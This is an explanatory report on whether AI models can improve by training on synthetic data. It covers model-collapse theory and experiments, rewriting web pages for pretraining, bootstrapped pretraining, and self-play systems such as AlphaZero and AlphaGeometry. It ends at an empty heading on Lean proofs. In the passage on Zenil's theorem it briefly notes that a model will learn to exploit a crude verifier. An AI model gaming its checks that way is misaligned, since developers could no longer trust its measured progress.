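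### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Developers have little reason to discard their existing human text. Suppose that in the bell-curve example each new batch of 100 numbers is added to the earlier ones. By generation $i$, the new batch is only $1/i$ of the data. Its error therefore moves the mean $1/i$ as far as it would if the batch replaced the earlier data, and the resulting loss of variance is $1/i^2$ as large. The sum $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original. Replacing the data instead loses 1% of the remaining variance in every generation.

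Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove a similar bound for linear regression, where each model fits a linear relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for the next. Let $E_1$ be the test error of the first model, which has only real data. In the simplest version, where the inputs vary equally in all directions, the error after $n$ rounds is

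$$E_n = n\,E_1 \ \text{(replacing)}, \qquad E_n = E_1 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \ \text{(accumulating)}.$$

Having more data accounts for only part of the benefit. If each round replaces the old data with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one, the error grows only like the logarithm of $n$, but still without limit.

They also trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data in this experiment were therefore synthetic. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, and they then trained a fresh model either on that collection alone or on the original stories plus every collection generated so far. Loss on held-out stories rose steadily when each new collection replaced the earlier data.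 When the data accumulated, loss stayed level or fell, although the later models also trained for more steps.

The results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers trained a series of image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details like glasses.

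Training on all the accumulated data also takes more computation each round. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared three ways of using the data, testing each on fitting normal curves, kernel density estimation (which builds a distribution by placing a small bump on each data point) and fine-tuning language models. Replacing the data each generation caused collapse in all three settings. Accumulating the data and training on all of it kept the models stable, even though the share of real data fell towards zero. When the data accumulated but each generation trained on a fixed-size subset, performance declined slowly. This last method is probably the most relevant to a developer with limited computing power, and the slow decline is a reason to filter data or add fresh human text.

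Theorists have also proved a result they call "strong model collapse", which seems to contradict the bound, though both can be true. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), synthetic data making up as little as 0.1% of a training set can halt a model's progress. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so a model could avoid collapse by their definition and still stop benefiting from larger training sets.

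Accumulation therefore addresses the concern that synthetic text will inevitably ruin future models, but it is only weak evidence against Reading 1. A model that still trains on the original human data isn't in a closed loop, and a bound on its error doesn't show that the model is improving.

### Why models become too sure of themselves

The bell curve might suggest that learning from one's own output always reduces variety. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that there is no such tendency on average if the samples are exact. Training on an answer $y$ changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$. Averaged over answers from the model itself, this direction is

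$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

When a model trains on its own output, common answers push its parameters often but gently, while rare ones push them less often but harder. These pushes cancel because the probabilities must add up to one, but only on average and only at the model's current parameters. A finite sample still moves the model at random, and over many rounds these random errors are enough to collapse a bell curve that is repeatedly refitted to its own samples.

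The researchers tested the argument on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence rose. Accuracy on the fifth of its answers with the highest confidence fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

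Most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, which made the model favour the one answer it happened to sample. The rest came from a common sampling setting that excludes the least probable tokens. As the model grew more confident, this setting excluded more tokens. The entropy of the model's own answers fell by 60% over the first four rounds. When the researchers removed both causes, the entropy stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

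One proposed remedy for overconfidence is truncated cross-entropy. It changes the training loss so that a model ignores any token to which it already gives a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. Models tend to be unusually confident about text they wrote themselves, so the rule filters out much of the synthetic material without anyone having to label it. The remaining data is less predictable and more likely to contain rare material. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported that the method, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, lets models train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. It appears to be the method that the preprint *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) described under the same name and with the same figure.

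The researchers tested the new loss on models of about a billion parameters over six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text. They counted a model as failed once it scored below 75% on questions about the oldest text, where guessing would score 50%. Meta's LLaMA model failed between the first and second generations with ordinary training, but lasted about three generations with the new loss. The 2.3-fold figure comes from this comparison, although the paper's conclusion puts the gain at 1.7-fold. On a broader set of tests after five rounds, the new loss raised the average score from 52.9% to 55.5% for LLaMA and by less than a point for Google's Gemma.

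The remedy requires few resources and could be useful to a developer who can't tell human pages from machine-written ones. But it delays a decline without giving the model a new source of ability. Sumit and colleagues found that, in their own loop, it kept the model's confidence close to its calibrated starting level but did not change its accuracy. The results also depend on the threshold. In a bell-curve simulation by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the collapse, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

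### From collapse to a limit on AI

*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) uses model collapse to argue that, without symbolic methods that search for explicit rules or programs, AI will not reach a singularity, a point at which it surpasses people by repeatedly improving itself. The paper applies the same argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Suppose that at round $t$ a model trains on the mixture

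$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t,$$

where $P$ is the true distribution of data, $Q_t$ is the model's current output and $\alpha_t$ is the share of outside signal. If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, nothing pulls the model back towards the truth. It then loses variety and drifts, much as the bell curve did. Zenil argues that predictions of AGI and the singularity usually assume systems that need less and less human or environmental input. He concludes that such systems would meet the condition for collapse.

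The argument depends on outside signal fading to nothing, but a system can stop needing people and still receive outside signal. Zenil's definition of outside signal includes simulator results, feedback from an environment, and outputs that an external verifier has approved. For example, a model that writes programs and trains only on those that pass a fixed test suite needs no human help while it works, but it still receives outside signal because the test suite checks every program.

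Developers' actual training doesn't meet the theorem's premise either. In RLVR, an automatic check marks the answers in every round, and developers can keep their human text for as long as they like. Zenil concedes much of this by calling the result "conditional rather than universal" and excluding systems that have fixed rules and an independent evaluator, so the theorem is much weaker than the paper's title.

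He also replies that nobody has a perfect verifier outside formal settings such as games. A verifier that is itself a learned model may collapse too, and a model will learn to exploit a crude check. These problems are serious, but they concern the quality of the signal, while the theorem is about the signal disappearing. An imperfect verifier can still be informative, as Li and colleagues found when they successfully trained a model against a judge that often reversed its own verdicts.

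Models can remain stable even as the proportion of real data approaches zero, as they did in the accumulation experiments of Kazdan and colleagues. This result doesn't contradict Zenil's theorem, but only because the theorem assumes that synthetic data always come from the current model. When earlier data stay in the mixture, they continue to keep the model from drifting.

A model's output can become less varied without the model becoming less capable. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues played better at low temperature, where their moves varied less. A proof that entropy falls is therefore not enough to establish Zenil's claim that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop.

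Zenil's proposed escape is to search for short programs that could have produced the data. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, such a search might find "print the even numbers", which also produces the missing 10 and 12. Searching this way is reasonable for recovering lost material when the data follow a simple rule. Zenil treats the preference for short programs as outside information. But neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, so if a built-in preference counts as outside information for his method, it should count to some degree for them too.

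### Improvement from unfiltered text

Alemohammad and Baraniuk, who had co-written an early warning about collapse, later found a case where self-training helped. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted base models with only the marker that begins a document and collected about 5 million tokens of the resulting text for each setting. They removed passages that overlapped with the test questions but did not select passages for quality. They then trained each model on its own text for 40 passes, changing its parameters very slightly at each step.

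Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older and smaller relative of the model that Sumit and colleagues used, improved on reasoning, mathematics and code. Its gains lasted on a common-sense test and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles. On school mathematics, the most varied text produced a sharp early gain that later faded. Training on the same amount of text from Common Corpus, a public collection, didn't produce these gains in mathematics and made the model worse at code, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

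The same procedure did not improve LLaMA-3.2-1B at mathematics and made it substantially worse at code. The model improved only modestly on multiple-choice comprehension, where the public text often helped as much or more.

Alemohammad and colleagues explain this as "latent capability resurfacing", in which training on compatible text makes abilities from pretraining easier to express. Qwen had latent ability in mathematics and code for the training to bring out, and LLaMA apparently didn't. The small Qwen model gained most from its own text, followed by text from a larger model of the same generation. Text from the newer, more capable Qwen3-8B helped less, and text from LLaMA often did harm. If the gains had come from new knowledge in the text, text from the most capable model should have helped most.

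The researchers also checked whether the model improved only because it had trained on material similar to the test. Training on passages unlike the mathematics questions helped as much as training on more similar ones. In a separate experiment, they used Pythia-6.9B, whose pretraining data are public. After self-training, they could extract only 34 text passages word for word, down from about 540, while the model's ARC-Challenge score rose by about 2.5 percentage points. The gain is therefore unlikely to have come from reciting memorised text.

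This evidence fits the latent-capability account, but it is indirect. The main sign that Qwen had hidden mathematical ability and LLaMA lacked it is that only Qwen improved. A more direct check would be to give both models many attempts at each problem before this training and see whether Qwen already solved some of the ones it later got right. The researchers treat compatibility between the text and the model as a hypothesis they have not demonstrated.

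If Reading 1 means that a closed loop can never raise a model's scores, the Qwen result contradicts it. The model learned from its own text, with no teacher or verifier, and some of the gains lasted. The brief gain in mathematics is a weaker counterexample, because a developer would need an outside test to know when to stop. The zero-average argument doesn't rule out these gains, because it applies to a single update on exact samples, and Qwen was trained for 40 passes over the same text.

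But sceptics usually mean that a closed loop can't give a model abilities it didn't already have, and the latent-capability account is consistent with this. The main experiment also used only one batch of generated text, so it doesn't show whether a second batch, written by the improved model, would improve it further.

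## Pretraining on text written or rewritten by models

Developers who add synthetic text to pretraining usually give a model a human document and tell it to rewrite the document in a more useful form, rather than letting it write freely. The document comes from outside the model, so the loop is open even when a model rewrites text for its own training. The benefit of rewriting still needs explaining, because the student model could have trained on the original document.

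### How rephrasing works

Rephrasing keeps a document's meaning but changes its presentation. The developer starts with a large collection of web pages, often sorted by quality, and writes an instruction such as "turn this page into a tutorial." The generator applies the instruction to one page at a time. Some developers then have a model check each result against its source. Finally, the developer mixes the rewritten pages with ordinary web text and pretrains the student on the mixture.

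Here is an invented example. Suppose a baking forum contains this comment:

> My dough took 11 hours to double all winter, kitchen's about 17 degrees. Moved the bowl next to the boiler where it's more like 24 and it was done in 5. Wish I'd known sooner!!

Given an instruction to write a maths problem, the generator might produce:

> A baker's dough doubles in size in 11 hours at 17°C and in 5 hours at 24°C. She wants it ready by 6 p.m. How much later can she start if she uses the warmer place? At 17°C she must start at 7 a.m. At 24°C she can start at 1 p.m., which is 6 hours later.

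All the information about the dough comes from the comment. The generator added a question, some arithmetic and a tidy layout, and dropped the chatty tone. The result looks much more like a test question than the comment did, which makes test scores harder to interpret.

Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-like training data well known. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) introduced the approach, and by Phi-4, in late 2024, Microsoft was using hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. The models were small and did unusually well on tests. But stronger models had written the synthetic text, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from clear writing and how much from distillation.

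### Instructions matter more than generators

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the process at a time. They trained student models with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on 21 billion tokens, normally half web pages and half rewritten pages. The pages came from the part of FineWeb-Edu rated highest for educational value. The researchers then gave the models 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

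| What the generator produced from each page | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original pages only) | 11.82 |
| Textbook-style passage of extracted facts | 11.81 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.14 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 14.30 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Table with a question about it | 14.83 |
| Maths problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |

DCLM, the best collection of unrewritten web pages tested, scored 13.77. Plain paraphrasing therefore did worse than choosing better pages, while the four more structured formats did better.

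Generator size mattered much less. With the maths instruction, text from the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave an average score of 13.80, compared with 15.31 for the 1-billion version and 14.76 for the 27-billion version. Changing the random seed moved scores by 0.16 to 0.49, so the differences among the larger generators are not much bigger than noise. Students of up to 6.2 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. A larger generator did help with one elaborate instruction, which asked it to plan before rewriting. Text from the 4-billion version gave 14.58, compared with 13.72 for the 1-billion version.

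Above a billion parameters, model family mattered more than size. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 16.55 over the four structured formats, about a point more than the next best family. Its text was not especially accurate, and in a sample of 1,000 maths problems only 68% of its outputs had complete solutions, while Qwen3 followed the format every time. But SmolLM2's outputs were more varied. Its most common opening appeared only three times, while 115 of Qwen3's outputs opened with the same words. Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's success to this variety, although it had also been trained on rewriting. Since the worked problems were useful even though about a third lacked a complete solution, models trained on them probably aren't learning much new mathematics from them.

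Models trained on rewritten text alone did worse than models that also trained on web pages. For text rewritten as tutorials, the average score fell from 14.30 to 12.32, mostly because of lower scores on tests of common sense and everyday language. The best mixtures were 60% to 80% synthetic.

Poor source pages were usable once rewritten. When the researchers rewrote pages with the lowest educational ratings as tutorials and mixed them with good pages, the student model scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good pages alone. Developers can therefore get more training text from the same supply of human writing by rewriting pages that a filter would discard.

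The gains were uneven, though. Text in the table format raised scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.72 points over DCLM, but lowered them from 9.25 to 7.66 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Niklaus and colleagues caution that scores can rise because the training data are better or merely because they resemble the tests. The rewritten text contained slightly less test material than the original web pages in a check for overlapping passages, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gains, but familiarity with the format may still explain a good part of them.

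### A model that rewrites for itself

If the generator has knowledge that the student lacks, some of it may end up in the rewritten text. Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, avoided this by using one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as both generator and student. The model rephrased the texts in QuALITY, a small collection of long passages with reading-comprehension questions, was then trained on the rephrasings, and answered the questions.

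Training on rephrased texts improved the model's performance by 16.6%, while training on the same number of tokens from the original texts, repeated many times, improved it by at most 3.5%. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of rephrasings doubled, and this continued through hundreds of versions of each text.

In earlier work, a retrieval system, which looks up relevant passages and shows them to the model alongside the question, produced a gain of 21.86% on the same collection. Rephrasing therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain that came from having the text at hand. Since the model could already use the passages when it saw them, training mainly taught it to recall them. Repeating the originals probably taught it their wording without making the facts easy to use in another context.

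The method worked far less well for anatomy. The researchers had the model rephrase textbooks, including *Gray's Anatomy*, and tested it on anatomy questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Training on the rephrased textbooks improved results by at most 3.0%, and training on the originals by 1.5%, while retrieval improved them by 12.6%. The books evidently contained useful information that the model didn't gain from training. Kotha and colleagues suggest that the method worked better on QuALITY because people wrote its questions about those particular texts, while the anatomy questions probably didn't come from the textbooks. If so, the benefit falls sharply when questions aren't based on the training documents, even within one subject. That makes the method less likely to pass the working test of generality, which requires gains in subjects that the training data don't cover at all.

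For the 8-billion-parameter student, replacing a 3-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion one added 3.8%, but going from 8 billion to 70 billion added only 1.2%. Training the generator on the documents beforehand didn't help.

This is a problem for Karpathy's "staircase of improvement". An improved student can become the next generator, but if a better generator hardly improves the text, the second round will add little to the first. Kotha and colleagues draw this conclusion only for simple augmentation such as rephrasing. A small model can already reword a page well, so a stronger generator might help more with a harder writing task.

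### Does rewriting help with ordinary text?

Question-and-answer tests favour models trained on text that looks like questions and answers. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) avoided this bias in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* by measuring how well a student model predicts ordinary web pages it hasn't seen.

The student model had 300 million parameters and trained on only 200 million tokens of real text, with no limit on computing power. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. The student's loss on unseen pages fell from 3.55 to 3.41 (a drop in perplexity from about 35 to 30). The researchers estimate that without synthetic data, the student would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to do as well. The improvement levelled off at around 32 rewrites per page.

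The researchers got more from the same pages by building "megadocs". One kind joins all the rewrites of a page into one long document with the original at the end, which raised the multiplier to 1.64. The other splits the original into pieces and inserts generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which raised it to 1.80. Putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. The researchers suspect that recovering a detailed page from loose paraphrases teaches the model more than paraphrasing the page does, because it is harder. The chess models of Finzi and colleagues similarly learned more structure from the harder ordering. Most of the extra benefit from adding more rewrites came from training the student for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit, or memorise its training text at the expense of its performance on new text.

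It is hard to tell how much of this is distillation, because the generator was far larger than the student and had learned from vastly more text. Kim and colleagues argue that distillation can't be the whole explanation, since the improvement was bigger for a student five times larger, which was already closer to the generator in ability. This is suggestive, but the larger student was still much weaker than the generator.

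They also compared rewritten text with text that a model wrote without a source document. This model was the same size as the student and was trained on the same 200 million tokens. Its text improved a single student, but the benefit disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many separately trained models, which is another way to remove random errors. Rewritten text still lowered the loss by at least 0.12 with the same averaging, so rewriting does more than cancel random errors. The extra benefit could come from the human pages, the generator's wider knowledge, or both.

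Even the best multiplier is modest compared with the growth of training sets. Epoch AI puts that growth at 2.7-fold a year, so a 1.8-fold gain in effective data would cover about seven months of growth. A result from such a small model may not carry over to large ones, but rewriting would have to scale much better than this to remove the limit on data.

### Teaching facts and raising capability

In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) distinguishes two uses of synthetic data. One is to teach an already trained model the contents of a small, specialised collection, such as a company's internal documents. The other is to get more general capability from pretraining on a fixed amount of human text. For teaching facts, Yang developed EntiGraph, which has a generator write about how the people, places and ideas in a document relate to one another. The QuALITY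 experiment by Kotha and colleagues is also about teaching facts. A model can learn to answer questions about a particular story without getting better at understanding other stories.

When the aim is to raise capability, Yang requires that the model get no help from a teacher. The thesis draws here on *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that trains its own generator on the same human documents as the student. The method starts from the observation that ordinary pretraining treats documents as if they were unrelated. A research paper may have matching software elsewhere in the collection, but the model trains on the two as separate texts and gets no direct practice in connecting them.

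The method has three steps.

1. A program represents each document as a list of numbers and finds pairs that are close together, such as the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, and code that implements it.
2. The researchers take a model already pretrained on the collection and train it to write one document of each pair, $d_2$, given the other, $d_1$. This means maximising the sum of $\log p_\theta(d_2 \mid d_1)$ over all the pairs.
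3. The resulting generator writes new documents from randomly chosen real ones, and a fresh model pretrains on the real and new documents together.

In the researchers' explanation, the two documents in a pair share some underlying concept $c$, so that

$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc.$$

To write a related document well, the generator has to infer the original's subject and then write something else about it. Given a forum post reviewing San Diego coffee houses, it wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans. It did this without instruction, which makes the method quite different from rephrasing. This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because the links between documents were already in the human text and the synthetic documents only make them easier to learn.

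The researchers tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters. In a smaller experiment, they had 10 billion tokens of real text and generated 75 billion synthetic tokens. Every model trained on 200 billion tokens in total. The baseline model repeated the real text 20 times, while the bootstrapped model saw each synthetic document once and repeated the real text 12.5 times. A third model, the "oracle", trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition.

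The baseline averaged 47.66% on six question-answering tests. Bootstrapping added 2.32 percentage points and the oracle's extra human text added 5.54, so the synthetic documents produced 42% of the gain from 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens, 125 billion synthetic ones and a trillion training tokens in total, bootstrapping added 0.84 points and the oracle 1.73, a ratio of 48%. The oracle for that run had only 482 billion distinct tokens, though a smaller test suggested that repeating text once makes little difference. Both comparisons equalize computation only for the final training run, and training the generator and writing the documents take additional computation.

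Bootstrapping achieved a smaller share of the oracle's gain in predicting unseen web text. Its improvement in perplexity was about half of the oracle's in the smaller experiment, but only about a sixth in the larger one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues say that most of their measures had little room left to improve at that scale. The bootstrapped model also slightly beat the oracle on two question-answering tests, so some differences between the models were small enough to be noise.

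The results also make it hard to separate factual knowledge from capability. In the smaller experiment, the biggest gains were on WebQS and TriviaQA, which largely test recall of facts. Yet 15.1% of the synthetic documents in that experiment contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones. The rate fell to 8.7% in the larger experiment, where the generator had learned from more text. The model apparently improved because the synthetic documents, taken together, reinforced what was in the real text despite their errors.

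This is the strongest evidence in this area that a model can improve its own pretraining without a teacher. But the student still fell well short of the model trained on more human text, which suggests that it improved by using its human text more fully.

### How much synthetic text current models use

Technical reports often state how much synthetic text a developer generated, which may be very different from how much was used in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes generating about 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English web pages. The training stage that used this material lasted 100 billion tokens. Only 10 billion of those were Indian-language text, equal to less than 0.4% of what NVIDIA generated, and some of that text was natural.

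Even this small amount accompanied large improvements. Scores on five tests in Indian languages rose by 4.98 to 9.82 points, most on school mathematics, and English scores did not fall. The model could presumably do the mathematics in English already, so the training probably made an existing skill available in more languages. This is useful to speakers of those languages, and a good example of extending a current system.

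*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also from NVIDIA, describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. A category that combines filtered web pages with synthetic versions of them made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. These figures don't show how much of the total was synthetic, because the category includes ordinary pages and other categories also contain synthetic text.

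NVIDIA's tests of individual data sets are more informative about the effects of this text. Adding a set of legal material, much of it synthetic, to a smaller model's training raised its average score on a legal benchmark from 64.6 to 74.7. In another test, NVIDIA generated new questions from the training questions of many public benchmarks. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while the average mathematics score rose only from 87.6 to 87.9. NVIDIA did not use the benchmarks' test questions, but people still chose the subjects and formats, and the largest gains came in subjects they had targeted.

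For some other models, synthetic text may make up a substantial part of pretraining. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Morcos's company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. DatologyAI prepared training mixtures of 10 trillion and 20 trillion tokens, and if all the generated text went into the larger one, it would make up about 40% of that mixture. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, says the latest models train on trillions of synthetic tokens, roughly as many as they do of unaltered text. Its claim is a broad summary of the field, not a measurement of any one model.

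Synthetic text also passes from one developer to another. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) came from NVIDIA's public collections, which mix real and synthetic material. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model that used one of those collections, it contains questions and worked answers that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated from mathematics and science texts. Kim and colleagues also list Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models whose developers used synthetic text. When a new base model outperforms its predecessor, some of the improvement may therefore come from distilling other companies' models.

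Synthetic text may also make training faster. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI claims that its synthetic data let an 8-billion-parameter model match the accuracy of one trained on RedPajama, an open collection of web text, up to 7.7 times faster. This is the vendor's own figure, so independent replication would help. Even if the figure is right, a student model trained on a teacher model's text soon levels off near the teacher's performance, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

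### What would count as new capability

The gains from rewriting so far are best explained as better use of existing human text, with some distillation where the generator is stronger than the student. This can still improve a model broadly, because more human text has made models better at many things at once, and synthetic text that works like more human text should bring some of the same benefits. But in these experiments, the student gained less than it would have from more human text or from looking up the original, and improving the generator soon stopped helping.

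In a stronger experiment, the developer would train a generator on a fixed collection of human text, have it write new documents, and train a student on both. The student would then have to solve problems that the generator could not solve in many attempts, even when given the relevant human documents. Those problems should come from subjects that the new documents don't cover. The gains should also continue for several rounds, with each student writing the documents for the next. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining has the right starting point, since its generator learns from the same human text as the student. But its published results are average scores after a single round, which can rise even if the student solves no problems that the generator couldn't.

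## Board games, geometry and formal proof

The pretraining experiments mostly measured a single round of synthetic data, but game-playing programs have kept improving on their own data over millions of games, until they were far stronger than any human player. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with random moves, practised only against itself, and reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. Training in which a system produces its own opponents, games or problems is called self-play.

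Two later systems from the same company, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, applied related ideas to mathematics and reached the level of olympiad medallists. Only AlphaZero clearly surpassed people, but all three systems learned mainly from machine-generated data.

### How AlphaZero makes its training data

The original AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by self-play, and AlphaZero extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop with four steps.

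1. A neural network takes a board position $s$ and produces two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The first, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each possible move. The second, $v$, estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search tries out continuations. In each of 800 simulations, it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions, or that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
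3. The program chooses its move using $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules determine the result, $z$.
4. Training moves $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ towards $z$, and the updated network plays the next games.

The last step minimises

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

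where the first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search runs 100, 600 and 100 simulations on them. The training targets are then 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%, so the network learns to prefer the second move before any search. The next search starts from that better guess and can use its simulations to find a still better move. Silver and colleagues suggest that the search works well partly because it averages the network's estimates over many positions, so errors tend to cancel.

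At first the network cannot distinguish good positions from bad ones, but a search near the end of a game sometimes reaches checkmate, which the rules score exactly. From these results, the network learns to rate positions just before checkmate as good. Later searches can use those ratings instead of playing the positions out, so the network learns to evaluate progressively earlier positions, back towards the opening.

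Self-play also keeps the opponent at the right difficulty. Both players use the same network, so they stay evenly matched as AlphaZero improves, and each result carries about as much information as a win-or-lose signal can.

### What AlphaZero achieved

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and then played 100-game matches against a strong program, with one minute per move.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
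|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were recent computer world champions. The training times were short only because DeepMind used so much hardware. It generated the games on 5,000 specialised chips and trained the network on 64 newer ones. A person playing one game of chess an hour without rest would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games.

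AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. It also discovered the 12 most common human openings without seeing a human game.

Silver and colleagues mention several chess programs that used self-play before 2017, including Giraffe, which reached roughly the standard of an international master with the help of hand-designed information about which pieces attack and defend each square. Self-generated games were therefore not enough by themselves. The stronger results in 2017 probably came from combining them with a deep network, a search that could improve on the network's own moves, and far more computation.

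AlphaZero's training loop is open, because the rules that determine the result of every finished game come from outside the network. It is therefore not a counterexample to Reading 1, the claim that a closed loop cannot improve a model. AlphaZero learned by working out the consequences of those rules, a kind of learning that Shannon's theory does not measure.

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the idea that synthetic data only improves what a system can already nearly do. Each training step on its own fits that idea, since the network learns moves that a search guided by the same network could find. But 700,000 such steps took AlphaZero from random play to beating Stockfish at chess.

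### Theorems that come with their proofs

Solving an olympiad geometry problem often requires adding a point or line that the question doesn't mention. A deduction engine is a program that applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts until nothing new follows, but it can only draw conclusions about objects already in the diagram. AlphaGeometry therefore combines a deduction engine with a language model. If the engine gets stuck, the model proposes a new point, and the engine tries again.

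The language model needed examples of useful additions, but few human proofs were available in a suitable form. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the developers instead generated proofs by alternating between adding random points to a diagram and letting the engine derive whatever followed. They then traced a derived fact back to the smallest set of steps that led to it.

Suppose, for example, that the generator draws a triangle $ABC$ with $AB = AC$ and adds $D$, the midpoint of $BC$. The engine deduces that triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ are congruent, because they have three pairs of equal sides, and so the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. The equality of these angles can be stated without mentioning $D$, but its proof uses $D$. The generator can therefore store a problem ("given $AB = AC$, show that the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal") whose solution begins by adding the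 midpoint of $BC$.

The engine produces each theorem together with its proof because it records statements it has already derived, rather than trying to prove statements it is given. Lample and Charton similarly obtained integrals by differentiating random functions. In both cases, the model learns to do something that its data generator can't do directly. AlphaGeometry's generator adds points at random and identifies the useful ones afterwards, while its language model learns to predict which points will be useful.

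According to an analysis in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, AlphaGeometry was trained on 100 million synthetic examples, with no human demonstrations, and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. The analysis calls this gold-medal level, while *AI for Mathematics* compares the system to a silver medallist. Both comparisons are loose, because a real olympiad has six problems from several areas of mathematics.

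AlphaGeometry's score is easier to interpret next to the scores of methods that don't learn. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) notes that Wu's method, which turns geometry into algebra, solves 15 of the same 30 problems, and that adding it to AlphaGeometry raises the total to 27. The paper itself claims that heuristic rules for adding points can reach gold-medal level. If so, a program needs less general ability to solve olympiad geometry than a teenager seems to need, and AlphaGeometry's success is weaker evidence that synthetic data can produce general intelligence.

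### Learning to prove theorems in Lean

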